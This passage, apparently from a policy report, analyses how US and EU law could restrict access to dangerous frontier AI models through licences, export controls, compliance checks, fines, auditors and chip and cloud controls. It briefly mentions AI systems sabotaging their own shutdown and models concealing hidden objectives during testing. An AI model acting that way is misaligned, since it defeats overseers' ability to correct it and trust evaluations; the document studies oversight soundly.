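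Under the bill, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement. The statement only identifies the company, its offices, its owners and its contacts, so the requirement is less than a licence, despite its wording. The bill gives officials no grounds for refusing a statement because a model is dangerous.

A separate section on emergencies gives the government real control over access by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means roughly a present or impending danger of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An order could apply to particular people or uses, or to "particular means or channels of access", so the Secretary could block unverified API customers without restricting verified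 defenders. An order would also normally cover any model later trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, which would help against distillation.

The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than that, according to a co-founder, so even an emergency order couldn't apply to them. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it. A bill meant to control access should let officials add models based on capability tests.

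The bill would also stop states from placing new duties on developers for reporting, outside auditing and verification of catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the clause targets laws in California, New York and Illinois. The clause also covers requirements for "registration, accreditation, or other approval" connected with releasing a model, so it could block a state licence without creating a federal one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that a federal law should displace state laws on frontier AI only if it meets minimum conditions, including giving the government its own authority to act when private checks fail.

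The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu, would require large providers to keep the technical ability to "terminate user access" and to suspend a particular account or pattern of use. It would apply to hosted systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and brought in at least $500 million in revenue the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a provider to use these controls after an incident listed in the bill, such as a system sabotaging its own shutdown.

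That bill deals mainly with systems that escape control. A criminal's attack would probably count only if the system had behaved in a way its developer or operator didn't intend, and had already killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. By then an access restriction would have failed. The duty to build the controls is still useful, because a licence holder would need the same controls to close an account or a tier quickly.

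### Where the power would come from

President Trump's June order disclaimed any mandatory licence. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that he couldn't lawfully have created one by that order anyway, because it relied on no statute that would allow it. Congress would have to provide the authority.

Under the major questions doctrine, US courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a new power of vast economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that AI licensing would therefore need new legislation. The government's best counterargument is that the doctrine does not cover national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had not applied it in that field. But in February 2026 the Court ruled that an emergency-powers law did not authorise the president's tariffs, and three of the six justices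 in the majority relied on the doctrine. Basing a general AI licence on an old statute would therefore be legally risky.

The government already has broad authority over exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the June directive as an "is-informed" letter, in which the department tells one company it needs a licence for a particular item. The law firm called it unprecedented to extend these controls to models and to providing access to them.

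The dispute is over what a company exports when a foreign customer queries its model. In Lawfare, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein found that model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But API customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that export rules exempt widely published software, which gives the company another possible defence.

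On the other side, Loveless sets out the case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and officials who fear that foreigners could unlock a dangerous capability can reasonably stop access first and settle the technical argument later. Rozenshtein, quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), thought the government had "at least a facially plausible" legal framework.

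That reading stretches a law about transferring technology to cover the use of a service. It is most convincing when the model's answer is itself controlled technical data, and least convincing when the customer wants help with an essay. Export law also exempts most decisions made under it from the court review that agency decisions ordinarily receive, which is a good reason not to use it as a permanent licensing system. Such a system would also be incomplete, because Americans inside the country would remain free to buy access.

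### Whether access to a model is protected speech

A law from Congress would still have to comply with the First Amendment. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get an export licence before publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, a restriction imposed before publication. The court then withdrew that ruling so the case could be reheard, and the government relaxed the rules, so the case left no binding precedent.

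EFF, the digital-rights group that brought such challenges, sees restrictions on AI models as a repeat of that fight. It argues that code carries ideas and knowledge, and that depriving the public of the best AI threatens free expression without making anyone safer. The argument is strong for a model's answers, because people have a right to receive information as well as to speak, and American courts have protected that right even for foreign propaganda.

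Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms as speech, since engineers write and discuss them, but probably not weights, since these instruct a machine and people can't read them as an exchange of ideas. Outputs would probably count as the user's speech. Mark and Scher would treat required approval for API access or open release as an administrative prior restraint, which courts can allow if the procedure is sound. Secrecy rules for AI research would face a much harder test, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger.

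The government can also argue that a working exploit breaks into a computer regardless of what anyone thinks of its message. A licence requirement limited to such functions is therefore more likely to be upheld than an order closing a whole model, which also stops people from using it to write, argue and learn.

In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films and set out what a sound procedure requires. The censor had to decide within a short fixed period, a court had to be able to rule promptly, and the censor had to bear the burden of proof. Courts apply these conditions less strictly to rules that ignore content, but nobody knows whether an AI licence would count as such a rule, so it would be safest to meet the conditions.

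### Safeguards against misuse of the power

A licence gives officials leverage over every company that needs one. The two House bills limit it in different ways.

| Safeguard | FRONTIER Act emergency order | AI Kill Switch Act order |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | A definition based on deaths, injuries and damage | A list of incidents, one of which must have happened |
| Reasons | A preliminary basis at first, then written findings | A report to Congress |
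| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | None |
| Appeal to the department | A decision within 30 days of the developer's application | A decision within 5 days, with silence counting as refusal |
| Courts | Only after a final order, apart from constitutional claims | A federal appeals court, if the company files within 60 days |
| Record of exceptions | Not required | Not required |

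The FRONTIER Act would have improved on the June directive by requiring the Commerce Department to describe the danger with reasonable particularity, say what Anthropic could do to end the order, and prove its case at a hearing. But the public lost access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks, so the episode could have ended before the department's 30-day deadline for deciding an appeal and before any court could review the evidence. Only the developer could request the hearing, which would again leave customers out. A judge should be able to pause a provisional order within days.

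The bill would also make this section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model as an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit is valuable, but officials could avoid it by citing another reason, such as ordinary export policy. The clause should cover any restriction imposed because of what a model can do.

Published criteria matter even when nobody intends to abuse the licensing power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said in June that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration. A company that doesn't know the requirements can't show that a rival got easier treatment.

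Exceptions to the access restriction need a public record. Just Security notes that the June order did not define the "trusted partners" who would get early access, and that a law firm promptly advised companies to approach agencies and position themselves for selection. The record should list each organisation that receives an exception, the official who granted it, the reason and the expiry date. If publishing an organisation's name would expose a sensitive defender, an independent reviewer could hold the name instead.

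Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, would likewise make a named person responsible for every important decision and have someone record any challenge before the decision takes effect. They also want a stop power that someone has used or tested. A regulator could test its own by rehearsing the suspension of one tier of access and checking whether defenders keep their access.

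### The case against licensing

Licensing could protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. Just Security argues that leading AI firms have good reason to seek a partnership with the White House, because official status as a trusted partner would entrench their position. A start-up that needs approval before its first sale may also run out of money waiting for it, while an incumbent keeps selling.

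The other fear is political control. The Center for American Progress warns that President Trump, whom it accuses of corruption and of retaliating against enemies, could gain sole control over what may become the world's most valuable information tool. Even fair rules would not fully remove this danger, because a company waiting for approval might keep its criticism to itself, and courts cannot review criticism that was never made.

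Supporters reply that the United States has long checked potentially dangerous products before they go on sale. Sexton (2026) makes this case for compulsory vetting of frontier models in *Check Before Launch*, and argues that their cyber capabilities, at least, are no longer theoretical. The opponents' own evidence also supports a statute, because if the government already decides informally who gets a model, refusing to pass a licensing law leaves that power in place without limits. The Center for American Progress itself wants Congress to write clear processes and requirements.

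To spare small firms, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating large developers and their activities as a whole, instead of individual models. This works well for risks inside a company, such as theft or sabotage by staff, but less well for restricting access, because an attacker would go to a small provider with a dangerous model.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulating now and build the capacity to act later. That is reasonable for AI in general, but the case for acting now is stronger for capabilities that providers already restrict to vetted users. A licence limited to those capabilities answers much of both objections, because a company could sell everything else without permission. The regulator would still need a firm deadline for deciding on small companies' applications. If it missed the deadline, the applicant could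 receive a provisional licence to serve customers whom another licensed provider had already verified.

### A preventive layer without licences

In a paper published on 16 November 2026, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia proposed a lighter system. He argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before anyone has committed a crime or reported an incident, so a law that applies only after either comes too late. As Biometric Update describes the plan, a developer would confidentially notify a regulator, assess and reduce the risk, and vary access by user.

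These duties would apply only where there is both a serious cyber capability and foreseeable exposure, which should spare most small developers and security researchers. The assessment would cover the model as customers will use it, including its safeguards, and the developer would repeat it after an update or a safeguard failure. Outside evaluators would have to disclose conflicts of interest and keep details that could help attackers confidential.

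Fusco's plan avoids most of the delay of a licence and gives officials fewer favours to grant. But the regulator could not threaten to take away a provider's right to sell, so other penalties would have to outweigh the profit from breaking the restriction. Some providers would also restrict access only if they knew their rivals were doing so, which they couldn't learn from confidential notifications. The regulator could fix this without revealing anything dangerous by publishing which models developers had notified it of and which tiers of users could have them.

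## Checking that providers comply, and making violations costly

Whether or not providers need a licence, a supervisor has to notice when one stops complying with the restriction. The provider is unlikely to announce it. It may approve a few more doubtful applicants, relax a filter for one large customer or review flagged accounts less often, without changing its published policy.

### How a supervisor finds out

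The most direct check is to apply for access while posing as an applicant the provider should refuse, such as a fictitious security firm. Suppose the standard tolerates approving 5% of unqualified applicants, and one provider approves 20%. Out of 60 test applications, a provider at the 5% limit would approve about three, and the one at 20% would approve about twelve. If the supervisor opens an investigation at seven or more approvals, it will wrongly investigate the provider at 5% about 3% of the time and miss the one at 20% about as often.

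Sending providers test applications from fake companies takes little technical skill, but the supervisor needs legal authority to use false documents and enough convincing companies that the provider can't spot them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists sting operations among 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on AI research, and police have long used them against people buying weapons materials. Test applications miss special deals with real customers, who may never go through the normal application process.

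Testers can check the filters by sending the same secret set of requests through accounts at each tier. If an ordinary account gets help meant only for penetration testers, the filter has a fault or the provider has loosened it. The testers need security specialists who can tell a working exploit from a plausible fake. This test will not detect exemptions that the provider has given to other accounts.

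Sampled logs can reveal such exemptions because they contain what real customers asked and received. But random sampling is a poor way to find rare abuse. If one session in 10,000 breaks the rules, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one, and the supervisor would have to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. The supervisor should therefore concentrate on new accounts, flagged accounts and the largest customers. It should also check that its own test requests appear in the logs, in case the provider has omitted records. Reviewers need expertise in the restricted subject and strict privacy rules. They can't read the conversations of customers whose text isn't stored.

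Statistics are cheaper to collect and require no access to the model. A provider could report each month how many people applied, how many it approved at each tier, how long the reviews took and how many accounts it suspended. If approvals rise from 60% to 90% in one quarter while the typical review shrinks from three days to ten minutes, the supervisor should ask why. There may be an innocent explanation. Similarly, a low suspension rate can result from either careful vetting or a failure to look for violations. Analysts can compare providers only if they all define the figures the same way. The figures can also help analysts decide where to send test applications.

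Incident reports can expose failures that nobody thought to test for, but only after something has gone wrong. They miss attacks that victims never trace to a model, and investigators need the provider's records to work out the cause of an incident. The United States also has no federal body that companies must report to. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that CAISI has no mandate to demand incident reports or enforce anything.

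Whistleblowers are the best source on deliberate violations, such as an instruction to approve every customer above a certain size. They are less help when standards slip gradually and no employee sees the full pattern. A supervisor needs a secure channel for tips and someone able to judge them, but no technical access. Paying whistleblowers also helps. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At those rates, a $1 million fine would earn an informant at most $300,000, which is not much for an engineer who may never work in the industry again.

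Inspectors inside the company can read the filters' settings, compare the model on the servers with the one that testers saw, and look up who changed a rule and when. A provider can change the settings between visits and then restore them, so the inspectors also need a change log that staff can't edit. This method requires the most access and the scarcest people, engineers who understand the system and whom the company can trust with its secrets. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher also suggests having several employees from different divisions sign regular statements of compliance, so that more people would have to lie to make a false statement.

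No single method of detecting violations has to be very good. If three independent methods each catch a fifth of violations, together they catch about half. In practice the combined share would be lower, because a provider that hides something from its auditor will probably hide it from inspectors as well.

### Why passing a test doesn't prove that a safeguard will hold

A test can prove that a safeguard fails, but passing a test is much weaker evidence that it works. Suppose a model refuses all 300 of a tester's requests. The true failure rate could still be about 1%, and at that rate an attacker would get through within 100 attempts 63% of the time. Real attackers can also improve their odds by learning from each refusal.

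The provider may also serve its customers a different system from the one tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution properly only during the test. An AI provider could apply stricter filters to accounts it suspects of belonging to testers, or loosen its filters after the test. Testers therefore need to use accounts that look ordinary and repeat their tests without warning.

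Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no amount of behavioural testing can show that a model lacks a hidden objective, because a model that conceals the objective during the test produces the same record as one that never had it. They accept that such testing can show that a capability is present or measure narrower properties such as bias.

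Testers can gather more evidence by looking inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But these methods require access to the model's weights and internal activity, which outside testers rarely get, and Seth and Sankarapu do not consider the methods mature enough to settle the question alone. Mehta proposes counting testing hours according to access, so that an hour through an ordinary API would count for a fifth as much as an hour with the full model. The exact ratios are placeholders, but the idea would stop a provider from advertising 1,000 hours of shallow testing as if they were thorough.

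These limits matter most where a restriction relies on the model or its filters to refuse requests. They matter less for checking whether a provider sold access to an unverified customer, because an auditor can determine that from contracts and account records.

### Which laws could reach an access violation

Three US states and the EU have passed laws that give a supervisor some of these tools.

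| Law | In force | Outside check | Serious incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | None required | Report within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | None required | Within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit | Within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
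| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Enforcement since August 2026 | The AI Office can evaluate a model | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of them requires a provider to vet its customers. The state laws require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so selling restricted access to anyone would violate those laws only if the company's own framework prohibited it.

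Even then, SB 53 may not apply. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack in which a criminal directs a model step by step into a hospital's network falls outside that definition, whereas expert-level help with a biological weapon counts regardless of human oversight. The laws of New York and Illinois use the same wording, so all three protect a restriction on biology much better than one on hacking.

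A developer can also rewrite its framework to loosen its access rules. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, so the public might not find out for a month. Many frameworks are so vague that a developer could loosen access without rewriting them. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%. They also found that some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation, and that it remained legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53.

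False statements may be easier to prosecute. All three states forbid a large developer to mislead the public about whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. For example, a company would risk prosecution if it publicly promised in its framework to verify every user of a dangerous biology model, then kept claiming to do so after it had stopped. Employees could report it, but California's special whistleblower protection covers only staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees, such as salespeople, would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's final text left out both whistleblower protections and outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

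The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can consider adding reporting requirements, which could include monthly figures on approvals and suspensions. Illinois will require an outside auditor to check each year whether a developer has followed its framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. However, an annual audit could come many months after a provider loosened its rules.

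The EU's powers come closest to dealing with an access violation directly. They apply at a lower computing threshold, and the code of practice that most leading developers signed treats help with cyberattacks as a systemic risk. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the AI Office can demand documents, then examine the model, including its source code, and finally require the provider to reduce a risk or restrict the model. The office would have to argue that a provider's looser access left a serious risk uncontrolled, which is harder than showing that the provider broke a rule. But if a provider offers commitments during an investigation, the Commission can make them legally binding, so a promise of vetted access could become an enforceable duty.

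The US federal government has nothing comparable. Bills requiring audits and incident reports had not become law by late November 2026, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

### Comparing the fines with the profits

A fine deters violations only if the chance of detection times the fine exceeds the gain. Suppose a provider could earn an extra $200 million by selling a restricted capability to anyone for three months, and the supervisor has a 50% chance of catching it. The fine must then exceed $400 million. Confiscating the $200 million would not be enough, because the provider would keep the money half the time, for an average gain of $100 million.

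SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so California would have to prove more than 400 violations. New York and Illinois would need to prove 135. The laws don't specify whether selling to a thousand unverified customers is one violation or a thousand, and a court might well treat a single change of policy as one violation. A future access law should count each unverified customer as a separate violation.

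Legislators reduced these fines during drafting. New York originally set them at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. SB 53 once had a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. An earlier California bill, which never became law, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If the computing cost $1 billion, the fine for a first violation could have reached $100 million.

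The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. At 3% of turnover, it exceeds $400 million once a provider takes in more than about $13.3 billion a year. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at over €9 billion. OpenAI reportedly had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, which gives a maximum of roughly $390 million, just short of the target. Its revenue has grown a great deal since, so a maximum based on 2026 revenue would be much higher.

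EU law bases the maximum fine on turnover from the preceding financial year, which favours a young company whose sales are about to grow quickly. If the regulator catches half of violations, the maximum fine deters only those that gain a company less than 1.5% of that turnover, or less than €7.5 million if the company is small enough to face the fixed limit. A better rule would let the regulator choose between a share of turnover and a multiple of the profit from the violation. The multiple would have to be above two if the regulator catches half of violations, and above four if it catches a quarter.

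A provider might also obstruct an investigation if the fine for doing so were lower than the fine for the violation itself. Christoph reports a lower limit, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for withholding information or access to a model. But *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, puts those failures under the same 3% limit as the others, so a provider can't count on a lower fine for refusing to cooperate.

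All these figures are maximums, and fines take time to impose. The Commission opened its first case under another law, the Digital Services Act, against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. If a provider values a dollar of profit next quarter at 97 cents today, a fine two years away has to be about $510 million to deter as much as an immediate one of $400 million.

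### Penalties other than fines

Suspension works faster, and the provider can't treat it as a cost of doing business. If a provider earns $100 million a quarter from vetted sales of the capability, a 50% chance of losing that revenue for more than a year would cancel out the $200 million gain. The main drawback of suspension is the harm to defenders. A supervisor could avoid much of it by barring the provider from taking on new customers while letting existing verified ones keep their access, though the ban would then have to last longer.

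Governments can also stop buying from a provider that violates the restrictions. US agencies can exclude a company from federal contracts, usually for up to three years, but the rules allow this only to protect the government, not to punish the company. An agency that depends on one provider's models will look for reasons to make an exception.

Liability to victims could be far larger than any fine in the state laws. New York and Illinois give victims no right to sue under their AI acts, so victims would have to sue under ordinary negligence law and show that the provider's carelessness contributed to the attack. A statute could help by requiring courts to presume that it contributed whenever the provider can't produce records of the required checks. Even so, a company with $20 million in assets can't pay for $1 billion of damage, so the threat of a judgment larger than its assets does little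 to deter it. Requiring providers to carry insurance would reduce this problem if insurers were willing to sell it.

The four laws in the table fine companies, not their executives. An executive may collect a bonus for this year's sales and leave before the company is fined. Since 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs of US public companies have had to certify their financial reports personally, and wilfully certifying a false report can carry up to 20 years in prison. But convictions are hard to get. The first chief executive to stand trial on charges of certifying false reports, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005 after saying that subordinates had deceived him.

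An AI law could require the executive in charge of sales to certify each quarter that the provider had told the supervisor about every change to its access rules. Because this claim is narrow and factual, a false certification would be harder to blame on a misunderstanding. Giving the duty to a junior compliance officer would mainly provide the company with someone to dismiss if a violation were discovered.

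### Auditors who need the company's business

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can pick a more lenient one the next year.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a change to how industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat were audited for pollution. Normally each plant hired its own auditor, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were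 about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. An auditor's judgements about an AI provider are harder to repeat than a reading from a chimney, but random assignment and second checks should still help.

New York and Illinois already make large developers share the cost of administering their laws. A similar levy could pay auditors whom the regulator assigns. The regulator could also bar these auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit and make them rotate every few years.

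Checking compliance first requires enough auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that Illinois requires auditors to be competent but has no licence, registry or disciplinary board for them. Accounting firms know how to check a company against written rules but lack expertise in advanced models, while many specialist testing groups have research ties to the developers. Malackowski and Malackowski run an AI assurance company that would profit from a new profession, but their description of the shortage is convincing. The quickest solution is probably mixed teams, in which an accounting firm examines customer files and technical specialists test the filters. A public body would have to accredit both and be able to exclude anyone who signed a careless report.

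### Regulators who need the company's expertise

A regulator can become dependent on the companies it oversees even if they don't pay it. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, the US aviation regulator had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing employees. Its staff did not fully understand the flight-control software involved in both crashes. AI regulators are in a similar position. Christoph describes the EU unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 staff by 2030. CAISI depends on companies agreeing to let it test their models, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them.

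The EU also plans to place more trust in companies that signed its code of practice and send them fewer requests for information. This rewards signing, but it makes a signatory that quietly loosens its rules less likely to be caught. The AI Office should reduce only the paperwork for signatories and keep unannounced tests as frequent for them as for other companies.

Competitive salaries would help regulators hire people who could otherwise work for a developer. Some of the people they hire will still come from the industry or hope to join it. Mehta would let company engineers join government working groups in rotation, but bar them from matters in which they have an interest. Officials could similarly be required to wait a year or two before joining a company they had supervised. A long wait may put off good applicants, so the regulator should also have outsiders, such as university researchers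 or another country's testing institute, repeat some of its tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat. The regulator should have to publish an explanation whenever their results differ from its own.

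## Using chips and cloud services to support the restriction

A foreign provider can ignore a fine, and a domestic one can fight a suspension in court, but both need computing power (compute) to serve their customers. A government can use that dependence to find out who is training large models, make chips or cloud service conditional on following the access standard, and cut off a provider that violates the standard.

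Few companies supply compute. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, while each of the goods under international nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Allison and Triolo (2024) reported in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the world market for cloud servers and storage in 2024.

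In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) considered control over cloud access more precise than control over chip sales, because a cloud company can end a rental at any time and already measures each customer's use for billing. Once a chip has been exported, nobody can take it back or be sure what the buyer does with it.

### Finding out who trains large models

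Egan and Heim proposed that US cloud companies carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks on anyone who rents more than a set amount of compute. The companies would keep records, report customers who match a high-risk profile and refuse service to those the government names. They would also have to cooperate with one another, because a developer could otherwise stay under the limit by splitting its work among several clouds.

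The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) went further in some ways. Cloud companies would generally have had to verify foreign customers, however little they rented, and anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer. Foreign resellers would have had the same duty. When a foreign customer trained a large model, the cloud company would have had to report the compute used and the expected start and finish dates. The department could then have ordered the company to close a dangerous account.

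The AGORA database of AI laws still lists the rule as a proposal. President Trump has revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. Both orders relied on the emergency-powers law at issue in the Supreme Court's tariff ruling. That ruling doesn't settle whether the law allows customer checks, but new legislation would be a safer basis for them.

Reports on training would support an access restriction mainly by warning regulators that another company might soon match a restricted model. Large models take months to train, so the warning could come well ahead and help regulators judge how much time defenders have left. But the 2024 proposal exempted American customers, and a company that trains in its own data centres has no cloud provider to report it. Egan and Heim suggested that such companies might have to keep similar records on themselves. Reports on training also don't show who will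 be allowed to use the finished model.

### Making supply conditional, and cutting it off

Belfield proposes letting only developers that accept regulation accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. Internationally, only countries with a certified system of regulation could import them. A government could add an access standard to those conditions, for example by requiring a chip buyer to vet everyone it sells hacking capabilities to.

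The US government already attaches customer checks to chip sales, though for a different purpose. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against exporting certain chips to China with case-by-case review. Its conditions require the buyer to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. They control who rents the chips but don't require anyone to restrict access to a model that runs on them.

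Losing compute could cost a provider far more than a fine. In the earlier two-provider example, a provider gained 30 by defecting. Suppose it earns 100 a quarter from the restricted capability and 900 from everything else. If it would lose all its compute for the next quarter when caught, a detection chance of about 3% would be enough to deter it. But, as with licences, a narrower threat by its cloud company to stop hosting only the restricted model is easier to believe. The provider would then stand to lose 100, and the detection chance needed to deter it would rise to about 31%, the same as for a one-quarter licence suspension.

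Cutting off cloud service also does nothing to a provider that owns its data centres. The government can withhold new chips from it, but the chips it has already installed keep working, so the penalty takes effect slowly.

### Renting chips abroad

US export controls introduced in 2022 stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but many could still rent them in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this gap. Sellers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies based in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's peak speed with the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that the limit equals 758 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips,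 or 95 servers with eight chips each.

Sellers must collect evidence of the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on who owns them. If the data centre doesn't supply it, the government presumes the seller knew of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before proceeding. The rule also covers an intermediary that rents chips to train or supply models for a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Chips already abroad can need a new authorisation when their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

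Earlier in November, Nvidia had tried a private version of this control by telling data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. An operator with 10,000 H100s could meet that condition and still rent 4,900 to Chinese customers, more than six times the limit in the new rule.

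The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, and had backed a bill to give itself authority over remote access. The House passed that bill 369 to 22 in January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), but it has not become law. Congress may now supply some of the authority through the annual defence bill. In early December its negotiators agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act, which includes provisions on remote access, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both houses still have to pass the defence bill.

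These controls could slow a Chinese company that wants to train or serve a rival to Mythos. They do almost nothing to stop an American provider from selling hacking help to anyone, because they depend on where customers are based and don't cover data centres inside the United States. The November rule also removed an export control on the weights of advanced models, though the government had already said it would not enforce that control, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

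### Checking where the chips are

Export controls also fail when people smuggle the chips. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with transactions above $100 million. Investigations are slow. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents chips to Chinese customers, and that US agencies were still investigating it in November 2026.

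The Chip Security Act, which negotiators have also agreed to include in the defence bill, would require a way to detect whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden destination. The options include inspections, company attestations and signals from the chip. The delay in a chip's reply to a server can show roughly where the chip is. Data travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a trusted server receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away.

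The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is feasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that the company could meet them. Nvidia has since announced that it will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report where Nvidia's chips are.

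The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved 42–0 in March did not require location tracking or a remote off-switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The blogger Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the inspections it allows need only be "periodic", so an operator could move smuggled chips before the inspectors arrive. Random visits would fix this. Even perfect tracking would show only where a chip is, not which model runs on it or who is using the model.

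### Monitoring and limiting models as they run

How much a cloud company can see depends on what it sells. When it hosts a model as a service, it handles every request. When it rents out bare servers, it knows how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but usually not what the customer is running on them.

Ansari reviewed twenty controls on running models. Most of those already in commercial use apply to hosted models. The table shows the controls that matter most for an access restriction.

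| Control | What it could add to the restriction | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying accounts and tracing requests | A record of who used the restricted model | In commercial use |
| Permission for each customer or project | Vetted access | In commercial use |
| Filters, rate limits and a way to suspend a deployment | Limits on what a customer gets, and a quick cut-off | In commercial use |
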